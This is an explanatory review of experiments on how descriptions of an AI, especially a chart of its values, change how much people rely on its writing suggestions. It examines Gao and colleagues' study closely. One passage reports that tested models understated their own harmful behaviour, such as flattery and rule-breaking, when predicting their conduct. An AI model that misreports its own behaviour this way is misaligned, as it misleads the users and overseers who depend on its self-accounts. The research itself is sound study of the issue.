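# Framing and Priming People's Reliance on AI Advice: What the Experiments Show

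## What counts as relying on AI advice, and how can a description change it?

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which a person's decision or writing follows what an AI system offered them. Psychologists studied advice between people before chatbots existed, and much of their method carries over. They ask for an answer, give some advice, and measure how far the answer moves. AI researchers also ask a narrower question: if the AI and its advice stay the same, does changing what people hear about the AI beforehand make them follow it more or less?

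People often encounter descriptions of AI. Many chat windows display a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. Developers publish statements of the values they want their models to have, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported for The Washington Post that Donald Trump and other conservatives accuse chatbots of bias against them, while Democrats fear that Trump's order on "neutral, nonpartisan tools" will tilt AI to the right. Some companies market their models as conservative, but when the Post put political questions to those models, even they cited left-leaning arguments more often on average, so a description can reach many users even if it is wrong.

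### Trust and reliance

Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, take the usual definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See. They define it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, point out that trust and reliance can diverge in either direction. Somebody may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, or distrust a system and have to use it anyway.

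The link between trust and reliance varies in strength. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.425 between people's stated trust in an AI and their tendency to follow its recommendation, which means stated trust accounts for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. The gap was wider in the interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), where students complained of the AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics but still relied on it more than on the human experts they trusted more.

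Whether trust leads to reliance may also depend on the kind of trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people adopted its view. If this holds more generally, a message about an AI's values could change how people feel about it without changing their decisions. Studies of reliance therefore need to record what people do, even if they also ask about trust.

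Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong or does not serve the person's purpose, and underreliance means rejecting good advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which requires telling the two cases apart. Someone who always follows a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but this does not show that they can tell good advice from bad.

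Both errors vary with people's trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, found that doctors working with a simulated assistant accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. A message that lowers trust may therefore lead people to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

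### How researchers measure reliance

The oldest measure suits numerical answers. A participant estimates some quantity, sees the adviser's estimate, and then answers again. Weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, the AI suggests 200, and the person settles on 140. They moved 40% of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. People typically move about 30% of the way, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022). Going halfway would usually be more accurate if the advice is well meant and the two estimates are independent.

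The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes, and negative when people move away from the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, add that it can be unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. For example, a person who guesses 100, hears 102 and settles on 105 scores 2.5. Researchers can drop such cases or limit scores to between zero and one. Liu and Sinchaisri tried several versions of these rules on their data, and the averages barely changed.

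A more serious problem is that very different behavior can produce the same average. Love and colleagues explain that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and copies it the rest. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a study of choosing a pension portfolio, reports a mean weight of 0.51 among people who revised their choice. Including the 77 who did not revise lowers it to 0.41. A description that led a few more people to dismiss the AI entirely could therefore lower the average as much as one that made everyone slightly warier.

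Many decisions are a choice between options rather than a number on a scale, as when a doctor picks a diagnosis. For these, researchers take the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and count how often the person switched. They leave out cases of initial agreement because they can't tell whether the advice had any effect there.

A switch rate alone doesn't show who was right. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 20 times, the AI is right in 10 of those cases, and each person switches to the AI's answer 12 times. Both have a switch rate of 60%. The first person switches in 6 of the 10 cases where the AI is right (40% underreliance) and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong (60% overreliance). The second switches in all 10 cases where the AI is right (no underreliance) and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong (20% overreliance).

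Researchers also disagree about which cases count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention under which a person has overrelied if they start with a wrong answer, see the AI give the same one, and keep it. A newer convention leaves that case out. As a result, "overreliance" can mean somewhat different things in different experiments.

For writing, the usual measure of reliance is the share of the finished text that came from the AI. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, divide the number of AI-suggested characters in the final essay by the total number of characters, using a matching method that counts the surviving part of an edited suggestion. They also record an acceptance rate, the proportion of suggestions shown that participants accepted. Participants who saw no message about the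 AI accepted about 9% of its suggestions, yet 36% of their text came from it. The software fetched a new suggestion every half second, so a writer could ignore most of them and still use a good deal of AI text.

Neither figure captures AI influence that leaves none of the AI's text behind, as when a writer rejects a suggested sentence but keeps its idea. Both figures also include words the writer would have typed anyway, such as the polite last line of an email.

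When an AI argues a case in conversation, researchers ask for the person's view before and after and measure the change. In *Personalized to Persuade*, between 38% and 44% of participants in each condition went from approval to rejection after talking with the AI. Some people may change their minds because they spent longer on the question. A comparison group that has no conversation, or one on an unrelated topic, helps separate that effect from the AI's. Measuring attitude change also doesn't distinguish people convinced by a good argument from people misled by a bad one. Ordinary chat records are even weaker evidence because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, they contain what users typed next but little about what they believed or later decided.

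All four measures are hard to apply when no answer is correct. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* for personal and moral dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. An experimenter can see whether someone followed the AI's recommendation, but has no answer key to show whether that was a mistake. According to Raees and Papangelis, most measures of appropriate reliance were developed for tasks with correct answers, which generated text often lacks. Researchers then need a substitute, such as how similar different AI users' essays are. Without one, they can measure a fall in reliance but need separate evidence to tell whether people are better off for it.

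### Ways of describing an AI

Framing changes the description of an AI while the AI and its advice stay the same. Value framing attributes particular values to the AI, as in "This assistant ranks family above work and gives little importance to religion." Priming brings an idea to mind before the task so that it influences what the person does next. The idea may concern the AI's motives or the person's own values, which could be brought to mind by an instruction such as "Before you begin, rate how much religion, family and work matter in your life."

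The term "comparative framing" covers two quite different messages. One compares the AI's values with the user's: "You rated religion as very important; the assistant rated it as not very important." The other compares the AI with a human adviser: "You will see one recommendation from an AI system and one from a human financial planner." In practice, comparative framing overlaps with other framings, because someone who has just filled in a questionnaire about their values and then reads a list of the AI's will probably compare the two without any prompting.

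*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes the neglect of advice to people's confidence in their own first answer and their lack of trust in the advice. A description of the AI most obviously affects trust. A comparison with the user's own values might also affect confidence, by reminding people that they already hold a view.

Descriptions of an adviser can probably change how much people rely on its advice. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advice from many kinds of source. They found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the descriptions may not explain the whole gap. In research cited by *Quantifying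 machine influence over human forecasters*, people adjusted less towards the same information when it was labelled "statistical" than when it was labelled "human".

However, most of the descriptions that Bailey and colleagues compared were about expertise. A message that an AI cares little for religion gives no direct information about whether its forecasts are accurate or its sentences are well written, so it is much less obvious that people would, or should, rely on the AI differently after reading it than after reading about its expertise.

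Some reliance has little to do with people's opinion of the AI. Satisficing means taking the first acceptable option to save time and effort. Accepting an autocomplete suggestion takes one keystroke, while writing a better sentence may take a minute, so a writer who doesn't much trust the AI may still accept its suggestion. Requiring a little effort to see advice can also reduce reliance. When Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a four-character code within ten seconds to see an AI's advice, they obtained it in about half of the rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they obtained it in a fifth. The codes always progressed from short to long, so boredom may explain part of the drop.

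A description could disturb this habit by making the first option look less acceptable. A writer who has just read that the assistant gives little importance to religion may check the sentence it suggests about Diwali more carefully. This could happen even if the writer's opinion of the AI's competence stayed the same.

### Reading the experiments

People who dislike AI may pay more attention to warnings about it and also use it less, so comparing people who noticed a warning with those who did not would show very little about the warning's effect. Experimenters therefore assign messages at random. Each resulting group is called an arm, and one arm, the control, usually sees no message. With enough people, sceptics and enthusiasts are spread roughly evenly across the arms, so researchers can attribute a difference in reliance to the message. With 30 or 40 people in each arm, one arm can still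 be keener on AI than another by chance, so researchers also calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large.

The size of an effect can be stated as an absolute or a relative change, and the two are easy to confuse. If the AI's share of people's text falls from 40% in the control arm to 30% in another, the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points and the relative reduction is 25%, since 10 is a quarter of 40. A fall from 8% to 6% is also a relative reduction of 25%, but it is only two percentage points, and few readers would notice the difference in the text. A relative figure should therefore appear with its starting level. Gao and colleagues report an average reduction of 20% after showing people an AI's values. This is a relative reduction, equal to about seven percentage points from a starting share of 36%.

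## Does showing people an AI's values make them rely on it less?

The 20% figure comes from an online experiment with 149 people, 76 in the United States and 73 in India. Gao and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each person to write two short texts with an AI autocomplete. Before writing, people in three of the four arms saw a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the AI, while people in the no-display arm did not. The autocomplete worked the same way for everyone.

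Gao and colleagues' study grew out of a concern that AI suggestions make people's writing more alike and more Western. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) compared Indians and Americans who wrote with and without suggestions from GPT-4o. With suggestions, the two groups' essays became more similar, and the Indians' writing moved toward the Americans' more than the reverse. People who wrote about Diwali without AI often described worship and other religious details, while those who used it tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Gao and colleagues kept most of this design, including the measure of reliance, and tested whether showing people a chart of the AI's values would lead them to use less of its text.

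### How the experiment worked

Participants each wrote two texts of at least 50 words. The first was about a favorite food or festival, and the second was either about a favorite public figure or an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The software chose the topics at random. As people typed, suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o appeared in light gray after the cursor. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. Participants saw 21,557 suggestions and accepted 1,060, or about 72 shown and three or four accepted per text. At ten words each, three or four suggestions could fill more than half of a 50-word text.

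To make the chart, the researchers picked 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They put each question to GPT-4o at least ten times and used the average answer, or the most common one where the question offered a list of options. In the resulting answers, family, friends and work were very important, leisure was rather important, religion was not very important and politics was not at all important. Freedom also ranked above security. Everyone who saw a chart saw the same values for the AI.

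The arms differed in what people saw before writing, and also in when they answered the same 15 questions about themselves:

| Step | No-display (40 people) | Values-only (39) | Survey-first (34) | Comparison (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Background questions | Background questions | Background questions | Background questions |
| 2 | Survey of own values | Chart of the AI's values | Survey of own values | Survey of own values |
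| 3 | First text | First text | Chart of the AI's values | Chart of the AI's values beside their own |
| 4 | Second text | Second text | First text | First text |
| 5 | Questions on AI literacy | Survey of own values | Second text | Second text |
| 6 | | Questions on AI literacy | Questions on AI literacy | Questions on AI literacy |

### What changed after people saw the chart

AI suggestions made up 36.4% of the average text in the no-display arm and 23.8% in the values-only arm, a drop of 12.6 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms.

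The researchers used a t-test to judge whether chance could explain the gap. The test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. The result was −2.537, so the gap was about two and a half times its standard error. If the chart had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur about 6 times in 1,000, a probability of .006. (The published table gives a probability below .001, which doesn't match the t value printed beside it.) Gao and colleagues compared three arms with the no-display arm. Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive, so they required a probability below .0167 instead of the usual .05, and the values-only result met that standard.

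People accepted 8.7% of suggestions in the no-display arm and 7.7% in the values-only arm, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .319). The AI share can fall even if the acceptance rate doesn't, because a writer who accepts four suggestions and then adds three sentences of their own has a smaller AI share than one who accepts four and stops.

A third measure, the modification rate, is hard to interpret. The researchers define it as the number of accepted suggestions that people changed, divided by the number shown. By that definition it can't exceed the acceptance rate, yet in the no-display arm it averages 11.4%, while the acceptance rate averages 8.7%.

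The AI share also counts any text brought in from another chatbot as the participant's own. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) told their 54 Prolific participants not to use outside tools and excluded 7 for doing so. Gao and colleagues gave a similar instruction, but participants whom the chart discouraged from using this AI might still have turned to a different one.

The values-only essays contained less AI text and were also less alike. The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between essays on the same topic. A higher score means that two essays are closer in meaning, and the maximum is 1. The average was 0.531 in the no-display arm and 0.462 in the values-only arm. Agarwal and colleagues found that the similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 without AI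 to 0.54 with it. The gap between the two arms was slightly larger than that rise, although the two studies didn't compare quite the same sets of essays. People in the values-only arm did not use a wider range of words. The number of different words divided by the total number of words was 0.771, compared with 0.782 in the no-display arm.

The first author also coded the essays' themes. About 60% of responses in the values-only arm included personal stories or specific reasons, compared with 39% in the no-display arm. One person described a cornbread recipe that other women in a small town coveted, and another remembered an elf who left new pajamas at Christmas. Generic happy memories appeared in 84.6% of the food responses in the no-display arm, compared with 3.4% in the values-only arm. The emails to a boss were mostly vague in every arm, with reasons such as "personal matters". Only 16.4%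 gave a specific reason.

These are large differences for a single screen to produce. The researchers don't report blinding the person who coded the essays to the study arms, so expectations may have influenced some of the judgments. Still, the themes and the AI share both suggest that people in the values-only arm put more of themselves into their writing, at least on topics suited to it.

### What the 20% average includes

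Gao and colleagues report that seeing an AI's values reduced reliance by 20.1%, averaging the relative reductions in all three arms that saw a chart. The averages in their tables give a reduction of 21.5%, or nearly eight percentage points. The reduction was 35% in the values-only arm, 18% in the survey-first arm and 12% in the comparison arm, and only the values-only arm differed significantly from the no-display arm. Someone who saw only the 20% figure might reasonably but wrongly assume that each version of the chart had been shown to work.

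The average has weaker support than the values-only result. Comparing everyone who saw a chart with everyone who didn't gives a t of about 1.9, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The corresponding probability is about .03 if every essay counts as independent evidence, but that assumption is too generous, as explained below.

The researchers also ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of all four arms differ by more than chance would explain. The arms did not differ significantly overall (p = .127). The researchers put this test in an appendix because they wanted to know whether each chart lowered reliance, not whether any arm differed from any other. That is a fair reason, since an overall test can miss a drop in one arm out of four, and researchers who predict particular comparisons in advance can test them directly. However, they had planned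 their sample to detect a moderate effect across four groups, which required at least 31 people per arm, and every arm had more than that. If the differences had been as large as they planned for, the ANOVA would probably have detected them.

### The chart was not the only difference

A more serious problem is the timing of the values survey. People in the no-display arm answered 15 questions about their own values just before writing, while people in the values-only arm answered them afterwards. The two arms therefore differed in both the display and the survey timing, and either could have affected the writing.

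The survey might tire people and lead them to press Tab more often to finish sooner. The no-display arm would then rely on the AI more than people who went straight to writing, and the difference would look like an effect of the chart. Answering 15 survey questions might also put people in the habit of giving short, generic answers. The study contains no evidence that either happened, but its main comparison can't rule them out.

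Comparing the survey-first arm with the no-display arm gives a cleaner test of the chart, because both arms answered the survey before writing and only the survey-first arm then saw the chart. AI suggestions made up 29.7% of the survey-first arm's text and 36.4% of the no-display arm's, but the difference was not significant (p = .114). This 6.7-point difference is about half of the drop in the main comparison. The other 5.9 points are the difference between the survey-first arm and the values-only arm, which saw the same chart and differed only in when they took the survey.

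Gao and colleagues suggest instead that the survey prompted people to compare their own values with the AI's, and that this weakened the chart's effect. The data fit both explanations. A fifth arm, with neither a survey nor a chart before writing, would help separate them. If people in that arm relied on the AI as much as those in the no-display arm did, the survey could not explain the main result.

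The participants who used AI in the earlier study come fairly close to that missing arm, because they saw no chart and answered a values survey only after they had finished writing. Suggestions made up about 48% of their text, averaged over both countries, so leaving out the survey before writing didn't bring reliance down to 24%. This is weak evidence that the chart reduced reliance, because the two studies differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues asked for four texts instead of two, and Gao and colleagues told recruits that they were collecting personal stories from around the world, partly to discourage people from relying on the AI.

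A probability of .114 doesn't show that the chart had no effect either. People varied widely in how much AI text they used, and a study with 34 and 40 people in its two arms would often miss a real drop of 6.7 points. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take roughly 200 to 300 people per arm, assuming a moderate correlation between each person's two texts.

Researchers can also deal with this variation by comparing people with themselves. Welzel and Vincent switched to a within-person design after their pilot, partly because people differ in writing ability and in how closely their own writing resembles AI text. To test a chart, researchers could ask everyone to write one essay, show the chart to a random half, and then ask everyone for a second essay. Each person's first essay would show how much they relied on the AI beforehand.

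### Counting essays instead of people

The t-test treats each person's two texts as if they came from two different people. The table lists 156 degrees of freedom, a number that depends on how many observations go into the test. That matches the 158 texts, since counting the 79 people in the two arms would give only 77.

This matters because people have habits. Someone who presses Tab often in an essay about biryani will probably do so again in an email to their boss, so the second text adds less new evidence than a text by somebody else would. How much less depends on the correlation *r* between the AI shares of a person's two texts. It is 0 if one share is no help in predicting the other, and 1 if it predicts the other exactly. With two texts per person, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + *r*), so the t value shrinks by the same factor:

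corrected t = 2.537 ÷ √(1 + r)

With 79 people, a *t* value must be at least about 2.17 to meet the paper's threshold of .0167. The corrected value is 2.32 if the correlation, *r*, is 0.2, so the result still passes, but it drops to 2.07 if *r* is 0.5, which fails with a *p* value of about .021. The result stops passing when *r* rises above about 0.37. Gao and colleagues don't report *r*, but 0.4 or more would not be surprising for the same person using the same tool a few minutes apart.

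These grounds are not enough to dismiss the result. Even if each person's two texts had the same AI share, the p-value would be about .04, which meets the usual .05 standard for a single test in a predicted direction. An analysis of the raw data could also adjust for country, which would remove some of the noise because Indian participants used much more AI text than Americans and the researchers balanced the two groups across arms.

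The test of similarity has a worse version of this problem because it counts every pair of essays on the same topic as a separate observation. This gives it 1,575 degrees of freedom, even though only 79 people took part in the two arms. An essay about food might belong to 20 such pairs. If its writer discusses something nobody else mentions, all 20 scores fall together, but the test counts them as 20 separate pieces of evidence. The published probability of less than 1 in 10,000 is therefore far too small.

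The other two arms give a further reason for doubt, because their essays were more alike than those in the no-display arm (t values of 6.5 and 9.0). The researchers had predicted lower similarity and tested only for that, so their table shows these results as not significant. In a two-sided test, they would have been highly significant. A chart may make writing more varied when people see it before a values survey and more uniform when they see it afterwards, but it seems at least as likely that the test makes ordinary differences between small groups look like certain findings.

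The mix of topics may also have contributed to the gap. Requests for leave resemble one another more than childhood memories do, so an arm that happened to get more leave requests would score as more uniform. The paper doesn't list how many people in each arm wrote on each topic. A safer method would shuffle people between the arms thousands of times, keeping the topics fixed, and count how often a gap as large as the observed one appeared.

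### How accurate was the chart?

GPT-4o did give the answers in the chart, but a language model's answers can depend heavily on the format of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o and four other models 180 survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a full written answer instead of just the option's number. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but both changed the models' answers, often by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking each question ten times in the same format, as Gao and colleagues did, smooths out random variation but not the effect of the format.

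The available answers also matter. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries without offering a neutral option, it favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. The chart's question about freedom and security offered no middle answer, and GPT-4o's apparent preference for freedom might have disappeared if one had been available.

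Technical settings can have a similar effect. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models World Values Survey questions. When the software picked words with some randomness, one of the models, Mistral, came out about as close to American opinion as other Western countries are. When the software always picked the likeliest word, Mistral was further from American opinion than Iran is. Libovický also found that models' answers to different questions aren't related to one another the way people's are. The chart may contain an example, since the AI rates religion as "not very important" but gives the importance of God 7 out of 10. Some people would answer like that too, but it leaves a reader unsure what to expect from the AI.

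Even if a model gives stable answers about its values, they might not predict what it does. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, a standard values questionnaire and then asked them to choose between courses of action in situations from real requests for advice. The values in the questionnaire and the values behind the choices correlated at only 0.32 on average. The correlation was 0.41 for the 47 people who did both tasks, so a chart of a human co-author's stated values would also be an uncertain guide to what that person does.

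This problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict their own behavior in tests of behaviors such as flattery, bias and rule-breaking. When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and what they did was 0.04. It was 0.09 when the question described the situation as a conflict between values. The models also understated their harmful behavior, so a chart based on a model's own account might make the model look better than it is. These tests didn't involve autocomplete, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

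Gao and colleagues checked that connection directly. They had GPT-4o label whether each of the 21,557 suggestions supported, contradicted or was neutral toward each of the 15 values in the chart. Most suggestions were neutral toward most values. About 35% supported the importance of leisure and 30% the importance of family, as one might expect in texts about food, festivals and time off. Fewer than 1% supported the statement that religion is not very important, and a similar share contradicted it. For politics, more than 99% were neutral. The first author labeled a random sample of 100 suggestions by hand, and those labels agreed moderately with GPT-4o's, at 0.668 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

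So the suggestions rarely contradicted the chart, but they had little to do with it. Most people share the values that did appear in them, such as the importance of family. The chart also left out the bias that had prompted the research. In the earlier study, the first food that GPT-4o suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, which a user could not have predicted from any of the 15 questions.

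### Did the chart inform people or just warn them?

A chart of an AI's values could lower reliance in two ways. It might help people recognize and reject suggestions that express values they don't share. Or it might act as a warning that makes them more careful with everything the AI offers, whatever the chart shows. In the second case, a user might forget the details of the chart but remember that the AI has a point of view, and write more of the essay without the AI's help.

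The neutrality of the suggestions supports the idea that the chart acted as a warning. If hardly any suggestions expressed a view on religion or politics, knowing the AI's answers on those subjects couldn't help people decide which to reject. The comparison arm also supports this explanation, because its chart contained the most information and had the least effect. But people whose own values differed more from those in the chart tended to use less AI text, which suggests that at least some of them took in what it showed.

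Telling people about an AI's bias can reveal something they would otherwise miss. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) gave people writing movie reviews an autocomplete that leaned positive or negative. Writers who already agreed with its slant didn't notice it until the researchers told them afterwards. One participant thought the suggestions were negative because the system knew the movie was bad. But that system had a strong slant on the subject people were writing about, whereas the chart described opinions that seldom came up.

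Gao and colleagues know which suggestions each person accepted and which values each suggestion supported, so they could test why reliance fell. If the chart helped people recognize values they didn't hold, those who saw it should have become especially reluctant to accept suggestions that expressed those values. If it made them wary of the AI in general, they should have used less of the neutral text as well. The researchers did not ask participants what they remembered from the chart, whether they believed it, or how much they trusted the AI, so the study can't show whether reliance fell because trust did.

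A new experiment could vary the message people see, as *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) did in a study of 669 writers. One group read that AI makes writing seem clearer and more relevant. Another read that it makes writers seem more politically extreme and less open to changing their minds, and a third read all four points. The researchers then recorded whether people edited an AI-written paragraph and whether they preferred it to their own. A similar experiment on values could show some people a chart of GPT-4o's real answers, others a chart with different answers, and others a single sentence saying that the AI may have values of its own. If all three messages lowered reliance equally, the effect would not depend on which values people saw.

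### Is it acceptable to show a chart that may be wrong?

Gao and colleagues write that their purpose was to present the AI as something that has values and see how people reacted, not to attempt the "impossible task of fully reflecting the AI's values". They assigned it specific values partly because they knew that models answer questions about values inconsistently, and they conclude that a chart can be useful even if the AI's suggestions don't reflect it. They suggest that later studies could match the chart to the AI's output, or restrict the output to fit the chart, but say that none of this replaces fixing bias during training.

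This is a good defense for an experiment, because the description didn't have to be accurate to test whether it changed behavior. But if a company put the same chart in its product, users would take it as a fact about the tool. Some would reject helpful suggestions because of a value that the AI never expresses. Others might see that the chart matches their own views and check the suggestions less carefully, even though the suggestions could still lean in a direction that the chart doesn't mention. And if a chart lowers reliance whether or not it is accurate, a company can get that effect without checking the chart's accuracy.

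A company could avoid most of these problems by describing what its AI does instead of how it answers a survey. Based on the logs that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, it could tell users that the autocomplete tends to suggest Western foods, celebrities and holidays first. Users could check this by writing a few sentences with it, and someone about to write about Diwali would know to watch for Western suggestions.

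## Does it matter whether the AI's values match the user's own?

Gao and colleagues expected people to use the least AI text after seeing the AI's values charted beside their own. They reasoned that the chart would help people understand the differences and that this would make them rely on the AI less. Only the comparison arm saw this chart, though people in the survey-first arm could compare the two sets of answers from memory.

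The prediction failed. AI suggestions made up 32.2% of the average text in the comparison arm. That was more than in either of the other arms with a chart, and not significantly less than the 36.4% in the arm with no display.

The comparison and survey-first arms give the cleanest test of showing people how an AI's values compare with their own, because they differed only in whether the chart included the person's own answers. The share of AI text was 2.5 percentage points higher when it did, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both arms were small, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 15.

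The evidence is also weak for Gao and colleagues' conclusion that a chart works best without a comparison. The comparison arm used 8.4 points more AI text than the values-only arm, but the two-sided p-value is about .14, and the values-only arm took its survey later.

The results for the essays were mixed. Essays in the comparison arm were the most alike, with an average similarity of 0.596, against 0.581 in the survey-first arm and 0.531 with no display. Personal stories or specific reasons appeared in 29% of responses in the comparison arm, compared with 39% in the no-display arm. But generic happy memories were also less common in the comparison arm's food essays, at 50% against 85%.

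### Why might a comparison fail to reduce reliance?

Gao and colleagues suggest several explanations. Seeing an AI's values lined up with their own might have led people to think of the AI as a kind of person and trust it more. A bar chart might also have made values, including the participants' own, look too simple, leading people to ignore it. The chart also didn't explain how, for example, the AI's low rating of politics would affect an essay about food.

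The experiment didn't test any of these explanations, and the researchers didn't ask people how human the AI seemed. The amount of AI text people used can't settle the question either. People who ignored the chart should use about as much as those in the no-display arm, while people who trusted the AI more because of the chart should use more. The comparison arm used slightly less than the no-display arm, but the study is too small to rule out either possibility.

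The first explanation also assumes that the comparison makes the AI seem more human and that people rely more on an AI that seems more human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) casts some doubt on the second assumption. Humanlike design did make people see an AI as more human, but its effects on trust differed around the world. The study measured trust partly with a game in which participants received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to an AI. The points they sent tripled in value, and the AI then decided how many to return. Having people play this game after seeing a values chart would show whether the comparison makes them more willing to take a risk on the AI.

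A comparison might also reassure people, since many of them probably shared GPT-4o's high ratings for family, friends and work. Someone who sees that the AI agrees with them about family may worry less about its suggestions, even if they also see that it disagrees with them about religion. The comparison would then lower reliance for some people and raise it for others, and the average could stay about the same.

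### Did people with different values use less AI text?

Gao and colleagues also predicted that people would rely on the AI less if their values were further from those in the chart. They measured the gap by adding up the differences between a person's answers and the AI's across all 15 questions, then dividing by the largest possible total:

value gap = sum of differences ÷ largest possible sum

A gap of 0 means the person gave the same answers as the AI, and 1 means their answers were as different as possible. The researchers then ran a regression on everyone who had seen a chart, to estimate how much the use of AI text changes, on average, when the value gap rises by one unit and the other measured factors stay the same. The coefficient was −0.025, so people with a larger gap used less AI text (p < .001).

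The size of this effect is hard to interpret. If the gap really runs from 0 to 1, then a person who disagreed with the AI about everything would use only 2.5 percentage points less AI text than somebody who agreed with it about everything. But the standard error of 0.006 is far too small for such a scale. The standard error of a coefficient is roughly the spread in AI use divided by the square root of the number of texts times the spread in the value gap. Here there were 218 texts, and AI shares had a standard deviation of about 0.34, so:

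spread in the value gap ≈ 0.34 ÷ (√218 × 0.006) ≈ 3.8

A measure that runs from 0 to 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so the regression probably used the raw sum of differences instead. If so, a person whose gap was one standard deviation above average would use nearly 10 percentage points less AI text, which is a substantial difference.

The study didn't randomly assign people's values, so this difference may have other causes. The regression adjusts for three measures of AI literacy but not for country, and Indian participants used much more AI text than Americans. Country alone could produce the result if Indians' answers were also closer to GPT-4o's, but if they were further away, the true relationship would be stronger than the published one. Gao and colleagues don't report the average gap for each country.

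The suggestions may also have suited some people better than others. Differences in social values, such as the importance of family and leisure, accounted for most of the result, while differences over trust, security and religion did not detectably contribute. The autocomplete often suggested phrases about family, and a person who cares less about family would have less use for those phrases, whether or not they had seen a chart.

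The no-display arm could help settle this, because its 40 members also answered the values survey. The researchers calculated their value gaps but left them out of the regression. If people with larger gaps also used less AI text in that arm, the relationship doesn't depend on seeing the chart. The researchers could also check whether the relationship was strongest in the comparison arm, where people could see the gap most easily.

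### Do people trust an AI more when it shares their values?

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) tried to vary how closely an AI's values matched a person's. They asked 89 people to imagine rescuing a hostage with advice from five AI agents. Participants first completed a questionnaire that ranks ten broad values, including security, achievement and self-direction. The first agent's advice promoted the person's top two values, the second agent's promoted the next two, and so on down to the bottom two. Every agent also gave the same factual warning about traces of gunpowder and the same recommendation to wear protective gear.

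The first agent should have seemed the most similar to the participant, but people rated the second as more similar. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect the setting was responsible. Security is useful in a hostage rescue, while a general commitment to self-direction or the welfare of all people may seem irrelevant, even to someone who ranks it first. A questionnaire about values in general may therefore poorly predict which values people look for in an adviser on a particular task.

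Since the manipulation had failed, the researchers set aside the five categories and compared people's ratings of similarity with their ratings of trust. The rank correlation was 0.46. Roughly speaking, when one agent received a higher similarity rating than another, it also received a higher trust rating about 73% of the time. This doesn't show that similar values cause trust, because participants gave both ratings within minutes, and someone who liked an agent's advice for any reason might have rated it highly on everything.

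Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that a mismatch in values may matter more when the stakes are high. In their task, a person searches a series of sites for threats, and a robot recommends whether to send in an armored machine first. The machine prevents injury but takes time, so the right choice depends partly on how the person weighs safety against speed. In a simulation, trust fell if the robot weighed the two differently from the person, but only when threats were common. This result is partly built into the simulation, because the researchers programmed the simulated people to gain trust whenever a recommendation turned out well by their own priorities.

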